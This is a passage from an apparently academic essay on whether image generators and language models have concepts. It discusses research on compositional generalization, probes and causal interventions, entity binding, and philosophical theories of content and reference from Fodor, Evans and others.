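
- The first received a map with every object marked on it, and could draw up to seven objects.
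- The second received a map with only one object marked, and failed when the map had more than two marks.
- The third received a list of coordinates, and failed with more than three objects.

In the first model, the update to each pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels and nearby marks. When Bradley rebuilt the other two so that they had to work locally, both managed up to nine objects, at least some of the time. This is good evidence that locality made the difference.

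A model of this kind can draw seven objects without representing the number seven. If seven cooks each fry one egg, they will make seven eggs, even if none of them can count. But the model seems to use much the same routine to draw an object at every mark, so local assembly is also a form of reuse.

The evidence from larger models is more limited. Bradley asked SDXL, a widely used image generator, for a photograph of a dog, a horse and a cat, in that order from left to right. Each word influenced different parts of the picture about equally, and the model rarely put all three animals in the right places. She also found some sign that the network separates different kinds of content internally. The internal effects of two words had an average similarity of 0.41 to 0.47 if the words belonged to the same category, such as animals or art styles, and 0.27 to 0.33 if they did not. Bradley calls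 these experiments suggestive and says it is still unknown whether local mechanisms explain how real-world image generators combine things.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Evans's constraint distinguishes a system that applies the same grasp of heat to kettles and soup from one that has an unrelated routine for each. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that differ in much this way. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it for every position produces a picture. Each internal neuron can also be displayed as a picture, which makes it easy to see how the network builds its output.

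One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. Over many generations, they arrived at a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layout but random starting weights, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

The two networks look very different inside. In the bred network, the left and right halves of the image become symmetrical in early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the mouth and the eyes. Changing a single weight can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network is a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only in the last layer, and changing any of its weights distorts the skull in meaningless ways.

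Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. The network handles the same thing, such as the shape of an eye socket, in several disconnected places (fractured), and things that should be independent affect one another (entangled). They suspect that large language models have the same problem. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have learned a single procedure for adding things up, or it may have had enough examples to cover each case separately.

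The skull is weaker evidence about new combinations than it first appears, because the second network received the correct colour for every pixel during training and had nothing left to generalize to. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured networks to do badly where examples are sparse. Their experiment shows that a fractured network can produce perfect output, but not that it would succeed with combinations that researchers had left out of training.

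The trained network might still be tidy if we looked at combinations of neurons instead of single ones. Kumar and colleagues tried this. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, and the bred skull still varied in sensible ways while the trained one fell apart. In other networks, however, looking at combinations makes a big difference. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained networks on several tasks and tried to disable one task without harming another. In one type of network, removing individual neurons scored 0.00 on their scale, while removing suitable combinations scored 0.47. This counts against inferring entanglement from messy neurons. It is weaker evidence about fracture, because two tasks can be separable even if the network handles each of them in several disconnected places.

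Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, provide more direct evidence that ordinary training can produce tidy networks. They trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes. Each of the 432 possible tokens stood for one combination of the five processes' latest outputs, but nothing in the data indicated this. Tracking the processes jointly would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each one separately would take only 5 × 2 = 10. The networks ended up using about ten, even when they had room for all 242. When the processes were not quite independent, the networks still began by tracking them separately, although this made their predictions less accurate.

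One experiment found a patchwork and the other found neat separation, and both used networks that are tiny compared with a commercial language model. Neither result settles what the large models are like. Output alone can't settle it either. *Learning the identity* (2026) gives the general reason. Suppose a network works in two stages, with g₁ producing an internal representation and g₂ turning it into output. For any reversible transformation *h*, another network could produce exactly the same output in a different way:

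g₂(g₁(*x*)) = g₂(*h*⁻¹(*h*(g₁(*x*)))).

Many of these differences are harmless. If *h* only rotates the internal representation, anything that is close together in the first network will still be close together in the second. So a difference in internal numbers doesn't show that only one of the networks has a given concept.

### People have mechanisms too

When a woman imagines a blue banana for the first time, the neurons in her brain add up incoming signals and fire if the total is high enough. Nobody takes this to show that she lacks the concept BANANA. Likewise, finding that a model produces a blue banana by adding numbers does not show that the model lacks the concept, because any system that has concepts must have some mechanism, and at a low enough level no part of that mechanism will look like a thought.

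Block agrees that mechanisms can vary. He imagines Martians who talk and behave as we do but process information quite differently, and says it would be chauvinist to deny that they are intelligent. His argument excludes only particular kinds of mechanism, such as searching a list. Someone who denies that a model has concepts therefore has to say what its mechanism lacks, and "it's only statistics" doesn't do that. One could say instead that the kernel models have nothing that stands for John in both positions, or that a fractured network has no single ability to add things up.

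This reply is a reason not to dismiss models too quickly, but it does not support the original argument. We have other evidence that people have concepts, whereas the pictures may be our only evidence about a model that only draws pictures. If Kamb and Ganguli's formula can predict a picture of trousers from patches and noise, and nothing in the formula stands for trousers, then that picture gives us no reason to think the network has the concept TROUSERS.

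### Which rivals could more testing exclude?

If a model learned only some of the pairs in the team problem and could then sort new pairs into teammates and opponents, it would have to be doing more than adding a number for each person. Tests with quantities could provide another clue, because a model with a memorization leak will consistently give answers too close to zero.

Researchers can test for patch assembly by leaving combinations that need new patches out of the training pictures. A model can place a familiar tree beside a familiar house by copying patches of each, but it can't draw a blue triangle that way if the only triangles it trained on were red, because none of the patches would contain a blue corner. Okawa and colleagues' models eventually drew small blue triangles after this kind of training, so they must have separated colour from shape to some extent rather than just copying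 patches.

Fracture is harder to exclude. Uneven results can reveal it. In March 2025, for example, GPT-4o's image generator drew a man's hand with an extra thumb every time but failed every time with an ape's. The network in Lake and Baroni's task was similarly uneven, doing better with green circles than with yellow ones. But consistent success doesn't prove that a network has a single routine, because enough training could have filled each gap separately. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can agree on all the observed data and still give different results when someone intervenes.

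Further training is one intervention that requires no access to individual neurons. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that networks with tidier representations are less prone to lose old skills when they learn new ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest looking for another difference. If a model with a single routine for arithmetic learns a faster method while solving calculus problems, it should also use that method in physics, whereas a fractured model would have to learn the method twice.

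## What evidence from inside a model would show that it reuses the same component?

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the classic account of what such a component would be. On their view, a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" forms a structured inner representation, which Goodale and Mascarenhas write as

I(a, b, c).

The symbols for introducing and for the three people are literally parts of the representation I(a, b, c), in which Ann introduces Bill to Claire. A system that can build it therefore also has the parts for I(b, a, c), in which Bill introduces Ann to Claire. The system can also infer that someone introduced Bill to Claire by replacing only *a* with "someone", and this works whoever *a* stands for.

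Fodor and Pylyshyn called systems of this kind classical. A designer can give a classical system gaps, for instance by adding a rule that only Ann may introduce people, but that takes extra work. A neural network stores information as patterns of activity across many units, and it could have two unrelated patterns for the two introductions. The fact that it can form one would then be no reason to expect that it can form the other.

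Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore posed a dilemma for anyone who hoped to explain the mind with neural networks. If networks lack constituents, they do not explain why human thought is systematic. If networks have constituents and operate on them, they are only one way to build a classical system, much as transistors are one way to run a program, and the explanation still comes from the classical theory. Paul Smolensky agreed that systematicity needed an explanation but rejected the dilemma. He proposed networks that multiply a vector (a list of numbers) for each role, such as the introducer, by a vector for whoever fills it, then add the results.

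### Behaviour and what produces it

Many researchers say they are answering Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) when they test models on new combinations. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) objects that most of these tests measure systematic behaviour, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about systematic representations. The paper compares this distinction to the one between performance and competence.

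Psychologists have faced the same problem with animals. In one task, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. Further experiments showed that some animals were responding to how much variety each display contained, so success alone doesn't show that an animal grasps sameness.

A test therefore reveals little about a model's representations, whether the model passes or fails, if it could pass without systematic ones. Where no other way of passing exists, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer from success that the model has systematic representations, but a model that succeeded without them would overturn their 1988 argument. Vegner and colleagues therefore want researchers to confirm the inference by looking inside the model.

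A model that fails even a good test may have suitable representations and not use them. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer whose task depended on several hidden variables. Researchers could read the variables off its activations, but the model still failed when the variables occurred in new combinations. It succeeded only after the researchers added a second network that received the variables explicitly.

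### Does the 1988 challenge still stand?

Goodale and Mascarenhas argued in June 2026 that networks with no built-in constraints to make them imitate symbol systems neither behave systematically nor explain why human minds do. They cite the inconsistent results of Lake and Baroni's network, and add that even a complete list of answers would not explain why human minds have no gaps.

In the most direct reply, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (November 2026), Li and Webb trained generic networks on a small pattern task. A model receives three arbitrary tokens that follow either the rule ABA, as in "tok49 tok13 tok49", or ABB, as in "tok13 tok49 tok49". It then receives the first two tokens of another example and has to supply the third.

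In the trained transformers, Li and Webb found an internal state at the third token that depended on which earlier token it matched and hardly at all on which tokens they were. They averaged the activations at this position over many ABA examples and over many ABB examples, which gave two vectors, e_A and e_B. They then changed the activations *z* for a new ABA example:

*z* → *z* − e_A + e_B.

The flip rate is the proportion of cases in which the model then gives the answer that the other rule requires. The rate was near zero for models trained on 200 examples, which also failed on new examples, and 100% for models trained on 100,000. With a vocabulary of only 100 tokens, it was 5% when the training data contained two rules and 95% when they contained ten. Removing features of the transformer that seemed suited to handling symbols made little difference. Multilayer perceptrons, a much simpler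 kind of network, showed the same signs of shared roles.

In another condition, each token always played the same role during training, so a model could go by the token and ignore the pattern. These models were almost always right on new examples of the same kind, but their flip rate was close to zero, compared with 98% for models whose tokens could play either role. Vegner and colleagues want researchers to look for internal differences like this one between models that behave alike on ordinary tests.

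These results are strong evidence that generic networks do not need special constraints. They also suggest that systematicity arises because shortcuts stop working when the training data are varied enough. Varied data do not guarantee systematicity, as Goodale and Mascarenhas could object, but people also learn from very varied experience.

A narrower limitation of the experiment is that the state Li and Webb swapped could represent the whole rule instead of the third token's role, because that token plays the role of A exactly when the rule is ABA. Either way, the model uses the same state for many different tokens.

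### Singular and plural

Such experiments combine several tests, each of which excludes a different possibility. Millière and Buckner illustrate them with grammatical number. A language model that reads "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. The question is whether the model has an internal state that represents the subject as plural.

The usual first step is to train a probe. Researchers run the model on many sentences, record its activations *h* at one layer, and label each sentence according to whether its subject is singular or plural. A linear probe learns a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, and calculates

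*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*.

The probe classifies the subject as plural if *s* is positive. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the layer carries information about grammatical number. High accuracy on nouns absent from the probe's training also shows that the layer marks number in much the same way for different nouns, as a reusable component would.

But the model may not use this information. One can hear from its hum whether a fridge is running, but the fridge does nothing with the hum. The second step is therefore to intervene. If *w* has a length of one, the researchers can replace *h* with

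*h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*,

which makes the probe's score the same for every sentence. If the model's verbs then stop agreeing with their subjects, while its other abilities survive, the information was not idle. Removing a random direction should have no such effect, and checking this helps to exclude the possibility that any interference would have confused the model. If the verbs still agree, however, the model may simply have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

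In the third step, the researchers examine mistakes. Suppose the model writes "The key to the cabinets are". If the probe classifies the subject as singular, the model probably went wrong at a later stage. If the probe classifies it as plural, the researchers can shift the activations to the singular side without changing anything else. If the model then writes "is", they have evidence that the wrong internal value caused the error and did not merely accompany it.

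The philosopher Jacqueline Harding calls this the misrepresentation condition. Millière and Buckner add David Chalmers's caveat that the test does not determine what a state means. The value is wrong only if the state is supposed to indicate whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone could instead say that it correctly indicated a nearby plural noun. Ruling that out requires a theory of what gives internal states their content.

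### Unit tests drawn from Fodor's criteria

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turned several of Fodor's requirements for concepts into tests modeled on unit tests, which programmers use to check that each part of a program works. The tests used artificial pictures from 18 classes with made-up names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. A "blick", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of rectangles with clean edges. For each of five image networks, a simple classifier assigned the names based on the network's output.

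| Test | What a network must do to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Assign names by layout, shape and outline | About 98% correct |
| Same type | Let a probe for layout, trained on ovals, also work on rectangles | About 75% correct in the harder version |
| Modularity | Keep shape and outline readable after researchers remove layout | Largely passed |
| Causation | Stop distinguishing layouts after researchers remove layout | All five failed |

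The probes had found a signal for layout that carried over to new shapes, and the researchers could remove it without much harm to the other properties. Surprisingly, the classifier still chose names with the right layout far more often than chance after this removal, so it must have relied at least partly on something else.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may have had a separate state for each complete class in addition to the states for its parts. A network that named blicks from a single blick state would resemble the speaker in Evans's toy language who knows every sentence separately, even though a probe could find the parts. The method of removal may also have been too weak. It deleted only the most obvious direction for layout, and when the researchers deleted more, the classifier got worse at everything.

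They also checked whether the networks might recognize the parts in early layers and combine them later. Overall error rates were roughly what we would expect if mistakes about the parts caused mistakes about the whole. But in most of the networks, the two kinds of mistake matched on individual pictures only in the final layer. The first three tests therefore can't establish that a network uses the parts it appears to have, and the fourth can't establish that it doesn't use them.

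### Keeping Alice apart from Bob

Language models provide clearer evidence of components that causally affect the output. In an example from *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), the model reads that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and has to say which city Bob lives in. It must bind each person to the right country. It can't rely on stored facts for this, because the next text may put Alice in Thailand.

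Feng and Steinhardt found that models mark the members of each pair with a shared vector, which they call a binding ID. The activations for country *a* in pair *k* are approximately

Γ(*a*, *k*) = f(*a*) + b(*k*),

where f(*a*) depends only on the country and b(*k*) only on the pair. The activations for the people have the same form. To answer the question, the model looks for the country whose marker matches Bob's.

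Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two markers by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the markers on the two countries. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 99% to 0%, as expected if the model now matched each person with the other's country. Swapping the markers on the people had the same effect, but swapping both returned accuracy to 97%. This recovery is hard to explain if the swaps merely damaged the model, since a second damaging change should not restore accuracy. Similar changes made with random vectors left accuracy at 97% or more.

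Markers taken from one task also worked in others, and the mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model from two families. However, a model used a different method for one question-answering task.

Later work found more variety. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a part of the activations that records the order in which items appear, and showed that changing it changes which items the model pairs up. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of nine models and ten tasks, found that order is an unreliable guide to items in the middle of a long text. Models supplement it with a mechanism that finds an item through its partner and another that points to the item directly. These mechanisms could still serve a single ability, just as a woman can recognize her brother by his face or his voice and think the same thing about him either way. To establish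 this, researchers would have to show that the different mechanisms lead to a common state.

Another limitation of these tasks, as Vegner and colleagues point out, is that the subject and object can't change places. "Alice lives in France", for example, makes no sense reversed. A model could therefore do well without being able to tell "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

### A protocol with four verdicts

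Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, included such reversals in their tests. Their protocol, published in November 2026, sets out in advance how much evidence a claim about an internal component needs. They applied it to T5-small, a small language model that they trained to turn sentences into formulas such as

help(agent = freya, theme = kira).

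The agent is the one who helps, and the theme is the one who receives help. Each of the 96 sets of test material contains seven sentences. Two have the same meaning, one in a simple form and the other usually in a harder form. Each of the others changes one thing, for example by replacing the agent or swapping Freya's and Kira's roles. The model trained on 64 sets and got every sentence in the other 32 right. Six of those 32 sets combine the passive voice with a relative clause, and the two never occurred together in training.

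The protocol then works as follows:

1. The researchers state which internal signal they think explains the model's success, and how they will detect and change it.
2. They set their thresholds on control models. Some trained normally, some have weakened access to the signal, and some trained on scrambled answers or too few examples.
3. They test whether a probe can read the signal from the activations better than the words alone would allow.
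4. While the model writes its formula, they move the signal from one sentence to another, remove it, or restore it in a hard sentence from its easy counterpart. They compare each effect with the strongest control, such as moving the signal for the wrong role.
5. They discard effects that depend on unrealistic internal states, or that appear in the average but not in the sentences where the explanation predicts them.

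The verdict is "causal-use" if the signal passes all these tests, and "present-only" if a probe can read it but there is too little evidence that the model uses it. The verdict is "unsupported" if the tests do not support the explanation, and "undetermined" if the evidence is incomplete or conflicting.

Cao and Wang's first explanation was that T5 tracks who fills which role. The verdict on this explanation was "causal-use" in all five training runs. In the first run, moving the role signal between sentences beat the strongest control by 0.337, above the threshold of 0.245. The verdict was the same for a larger T5 model. On part of another benchmark, it was "causal-use" in two of three runs and undetermined in the third.

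The second explanation relied on geometric structures spread across the network. None of the 36 candidates passed, so the verdict was "unsupported". Cao and Wang limit this verdict to the three kinds of structure they searched for. They planted a known signal to confirm that their search could find one of these kinds, but did not run this check for the other two.

They then compared the protocol with simpler methods on 41 cases in which they knew whether the model used the signal. The model did not use it in 34 of these cases. Assuming that the model uses every readable signal gave the wrong answer in 13 of the 34, and relying on interventions without further checks gave the wrong answer in seven. The full protocol made one such mistake. It also correctly identified all seven signals that the models did use, and was inconclusive in six cases.

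This is good evidence that probes alone are a poor guide to what a model uses. But the protocol is also weakest at distinguishing information a model uses from information that is only present. On new control models, it recognized only one of two "present-only" cases for the first explanation and one of three for the second. The sentences were also artificial, and nobody has yet tried the protocol on a large language model.

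### When separate factors fail to combine

Binding concerns which elements belong together. A model also has to represent the elements themselves in a form that works in new combinations. The simplest form is additive, so that the vector for a red square is the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square:

*u*(red, square) = *u*(red) + *u*(square).

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that image classifiers move towards this form when they train on many different combinations. Training on four times as many pictures of the same combinations helped little, and accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80 percentage points lower than on familiar ones. Training on more combinations helped far more.

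When the training data covered less than about 10% of the possible combinations, the classifiers did no better than chance on the rest. At around 25%, probes trained on every combination could read both properties perfectly, but from there up to about 75%, the classifiers themselves got only 60% to 80% of the new combinations right. In this range, the information about each property was present, but apparently in a form that varied with the other property. Above 75%, the additive formula explained more than 80% of the variation in the internal vectors, and accuracy on new combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets.

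An additive form makes it easy to fill in missing combinations, as with the holiday cottage rents. Uselis and colleagues proved that in an ideal case, where the vectors are exactly additive and sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to predict all the others correctly. The pretrained networks CLIP and DINO came close to this for some properties, with accuracy above 90%, but not for others.

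Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, looked for a similar connection in four image generators. One of their prompts asks for a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. They trained linear probes to identify the animal, the food and the clothing from the generator's activations. The generators did best on the same types of prompt as the probes, and this relationship explained between 49% and 76% of the variation in the generators' success. The correlation does not show that the readable elements caused the success, because a difficult prompt could hurt both the probe and the generator.

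Redhardt and colleagues also proved that if a model handles nearly all combinations correctly, and these require sufficiently different outputs, then some decoder can recover the elements. Finding a decoder therefore adds little evidence beyond the model's success. The fact that a simple linear probe was enough is more informative, because the proof does not guarantee that one will work.

In a separate experiment, they gave simple networks the elements as separate inputs. In the networks that failed on new combinations, probes could no longer recover the elements well from the deeper layers. Liang, Qian and colleagues studied this kind of failure in detail in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025). Their networks received a horizontal coordinate *x* and a vertical coordinate *y* as separate inputs and had to draw a blurred dot at that position.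 The training pictures included every value of *x* and every value of *y*, but no dots in a central square.

When Liang and colleagues asked for a dot in that square, the networks drew several dots at once. They had superimposed training pictures that matched one coordinate or the other. Let *k*ₓ be 1 if a training picture has the right *x* and 0 otherwise, and define *k*ᵧ in the same way for *y*. The networks behaved roughly as if they selected pictures by

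*k*ₓ + *k*ᵧ − *k*ₓ*k*ᵧ,

which is 1 if either coordinate matches. The right position has to satisfy both conditions, which corresponds to the product *k*ₓ*k*ᵧ. The networks had the right elements but combined them with "or" where the task required "and". Their later layers also mixed the two coordinates together, although the inputs had kept them apart.

Liang and colleagues solved the problem either by making the network paint each coordinate onto the picture grid separately or by training it on horizontal and vertical lines first. With either change, the network could draw dots in the missing square after far fewer training examples. A model with separate components at one layer may therefore still fail to combine them correctly. Researchers also have to intervene while the model produces a new combination and check that the later layers still use those components.

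### Common ability, symbol system or something weaker?

Suppose probes can read an internal state in varied settings, changing it alters the output as predicted, wrong values in it explain the model's errors, and all this holds in new combinations. These results would be strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on a list of stored answers or a set of unrelated routines, at least in the range of cases the researchers tested. They would also support Evans's idea of a single ability at work in many thoughts, provided that the model has thoughts.

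The best current evidence of this kind concerns roles and pairings. It shows that T5 has a reusable way to mark who helps whom, and that larger language models have a reusable way to mark which country goes with which person. Marking roles and pairings is an important part of combining concepts, because the same elements in different roles make a different thought. But the country marker works equally well for France and Thailand, so it is not itself a concept of either country.

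A classical symbol system requires more. In I(a, b, c), the symbol *a* is a separate part of the expression. The vector f(*a*) + b(*k*) has no separate part for the country, just as the number 5 has no separate part for the 2 in 2 + 3. But a long vector, unlike a single number, can preserve both contributions if they point in sufficiently different directions. Feng and Steinhardt could change the pairing without losing the country, so the model responds to each contribution separately. These vectors may therefore qualify if constituents only have to play the right causal role, but not if constituents have to be literal parts. Millière and Buckner consider it an open question whether such models implement a classical system.

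The answer matters less here than it did in 1988. Fodor and Pylyshyn's second option, that a network merely implements a classical system, would count against replacing the classical theory of mind, but it would support the claim that a model has concepts, because the model would then have the constituents that they required.

A component can also pass these tests without being a concept. The £100 that the rent program adds for a sea view would pass them, but the program can't wonder whether a cottage has a sea view or infer that a cottage with one must be near the coast. T5's role signal is more flexible than a price, but the experiments only show T5 using it to turn sentences into formulas.

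## What do theories that treat concepts as mental representations say about these models?

A researcher can find a reusable component inside a model without knowing whether it is about dogs, about the word "dog" or about nothing at all. Jerry Fodor spent much of his career on the corresponding problem for minds. He held that having a belief means standing in a certain computational relation to an inner representation. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Review of Jerry A. Fodor's Concepts Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong*, give the example of Amy, who believes that cats have whiskers. On Fodor's view, she has an inner representation with that content, and the parts of that representation are her concepts.

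### Symbols and their causes

Fodor argued that the concept DOG has no internal structure, so a person can have it without knowing a definition of dogs or holding any particular belief about them. To a first approximation, he held that DOG is about dogs because there is a law that dogs cause DOG to occur in the thinker's mind. The complex concept DOG OWNER needs no law of its own, because it refers to dog owners in virtue of what its parts refer to and how they fit together.

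This first approximation leaves no room for mistakes. A fox at dusk can also cause DOG, and if every cause counted, DOG would mean "dog or fox" and nobody could misapply it to a fox. Fodor's solution was that some causes depend on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives three conditions. A symbol "X" means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
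2. Anything else that causes "X"s does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at the time in question and is not just a matter of history.

Foxes trigger the concept DOG only because dogs do and people mistake foxes for dogs. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still trigger it if foxes did not. The third condition is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's, where a bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivating does not mean "food".

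Training data give a language model a historical link to dogs: people saw dogs and wrote about them, and training fitted the model to what they wrote. If all contact between real dogs and a finished text-only model ended, the model would respond to the word "dog" exactly as before. But users might supply a current link. When a woman sees a dog in her garden and types a question about it, the model enters the state it usually enters when dogs come up. If the animal is really a fox, the model enters the same state, but only because she mistook the fox for a dog.

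However, this link depends on the word "dog". If English speakers began to call dogs "wugs", the word "dog" would still trigger the model's state, but dogs no longer would. By Fodor's conditions, the state seems to mean the word rather than the animal. People face a version of the same problem, because dogs affect their thoughts only through patterns on the retina and other sensory signals. No single pattern is essential for people, so it is hard to find one law on which all the others depend. Similarly, a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, which makes it a better candidate for being about the bridge than a state that responds to one English word.

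Another objection to Fodor is that a surgeon could trigger DOG with an electrode whether or not dogs trigger it, which violates the second condition. Researchers do much the same to models when they add a component for "blue" to the activations. A strict reading of the theory would therefore deny content to brains as well as models, which is a reason to doubt the theory rather than to treat models differently from brains.

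New combinations are evidence only about Fodor's requirement that concepts compose. A model can draw an avocado armchair without having encountered one, as long as it has encountered avocados and armchairs and can join the two symbols. But it could join the symbols equally well if they represented words or codes instead of avocados and armchairs. There is also still little evidence that image networks build their representation of a whole from their representations of its parts. Lovering and Pavlick looked for this connection and did not find it.

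An image generator fits both parts of Fodor's theory poorly. Its internal states cause pictures of dogs, whereas Fodor requires dogs to cause the states, and nobody has shown that it combines symbols as thoughts do. A language model that also accepts photographs has a better claim to possessing concepts, because dogs can affect it through a camera and there is good evidence that such models track which items belong together. Whether its states are about dogs would still depend on solving the problem of the intermediate causes.

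### Inheriting reference from other people

Philosophers who give history a larger role view language models more favorably. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) start from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In their example, Luke knows nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano except what he read in one false sentence, which credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be referring to anyone.

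Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. People can also talk about elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart, because they rely on others who can. If a model were trained on the sentence that Luke read, its word would also refer to Peano, provided that the model too belongs to the community.

Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to settle this question. They imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to communicate through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. Most people would probably say Izzy has joined our linguistic community. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out, and readers may count him as a member because they already assume he has thoughts.

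Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history is not enough to determine what it refers to. Saul Kripke, whose work inspired much of this tradition, thought that someone who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Ostertag adds that history cannot explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Wherever people have encountered water, they have also encountered oxygen, so the word's history connects it to both.

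Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also argue that meaning requires intentions. Suppose that Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else thinks she means the sports equipment. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to determine what she said. Even when a word has a settled meaning in each dialect, as "boot" does, the speaker must intend to use one dialect or another. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models' outputs have no literal meaning, because models lack such intentions.

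DALL·E 2 drew both kinds of bat for a single prompt, as one would expect if nothing had determined which kind was meant. A language model usually goes on to write about either wings or cricket, so some internal state helps determine which meaning it uses, as Sita's intention does for her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that this state is an intention. But Sita's intention involves her concept of the animal, so it would be circular to deny that a model has intentions because it lacks concepts, and then use the missing intentions as evidence that it lacks concepts.

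Others think reference needs less. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Steffen Koch that a model's design can replace the intention, since developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp goes further and argues that mechanical repetition can be enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply a similar idea to a program that only picks single words at random from a collection of texts. Even this program could produce a "Shakespeare" that refers to the poet, because the word would inherit its reference from the original text.

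If that is right, inherited reference is very little evidence that a model has concepts. Nobody thinks that the random program has the concept SHAKESPEARE, or that a photocopier has the concepts on the page. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model refers to anything. A harder case for Lederman and Mahowald is a model that introduces a new name, for example for part of a picture it has made out of keyboard characters, because it can't inherit the reference of a name that nobody has used before. They suggest that such a model may have the necessary intentions if attributing them best explains its behaviour.

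### Giving internal states something to be wrong about

If concepts are mental representations, whether a model has them depends more on whether its internal states are about the world than on whether its words are. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, compare a model with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. They argue that for a state to be about something in the world, it needs a causal connection through which it carries information about that thing, and a history of learning or selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. This function makes error possible, because a state that fails to perform it can misrepresent.

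Training text can provide the causal connection indirectly. Most people also know about enriched uranium only from others, yet their thoughts are about uranium. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise traces any grounding that models have to the ways people's dealings with the world have shaped language. The function is harder to find, because the standard of success in predicting the next token concerns only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière find a better standard in later training, when people rank a model's answers and prefer truthful ones.

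People who rank a model's answers can reward only what they believe to be true, so a convincing falsehood earns the same reward as a truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar dispute about rabbits. If certain neurons make a rabbit freeze when it sees a dog or anything that looks like one, their function might be to detect dogs or dog look-alikes. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander replied that only real dogs eat rabbits. Nothing comparable separates truth from plausibility when people rank answers. Training that rewards a computer program only if it runs would be closer to the rabbit's situation, but it would help only with states about programs.

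On this account, a text-only model may be better connected to the world than a model trained on pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider DALL·E 2 a poor candidate for such a connection because it learned to match and produce pictures without any standard of truth. They are more optimistic about GPT-4, which can learn from its prompt to do tasks involving pictures. Neither judgment depends on whether the model produces new combinations, since a state can be about avocados without combining with anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière also do not claim that a model with such states understands anything.

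### Why a pet fish is not half pet and half fish

Fodor's simple symbols contain no information about what dogs are like, but psychologists have mostly studied concepts as stored information. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch proposed that people sort things by prototypes, sets of properties that members of a category typically have. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, penguins have enough of the typical properties to count as birds, but people categorize such atypical examples more slowly and less accurately. On the simplest version of the theory, having the concept BIRD means having such a prototype and using it to recognize birds.

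Prototypes do not combine in any obvious way. A goldfish is a good example of a pet fish but a poor example of a pet or a fish. If a typical pet weighs five kilograms and a typical fish weighs one, any average of the two lies between one and five kilograms, but a goldfish weighs far less than one. Other features are similarly hard to combine, since a goldfish lacks the fur and legs of a typical pet and does not live in the sea like a typical fish.

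In *The red Herring and the pet fish*, Fodor and Lepore (1996) defended the argument from such cases that concepts are not prototypes. They argued that concepts must be compositional because people can form endlessly many of them, but prototypes are not compositional. Two earlier papers had suggested that prototypes fail to combine only in rather exotic cases.

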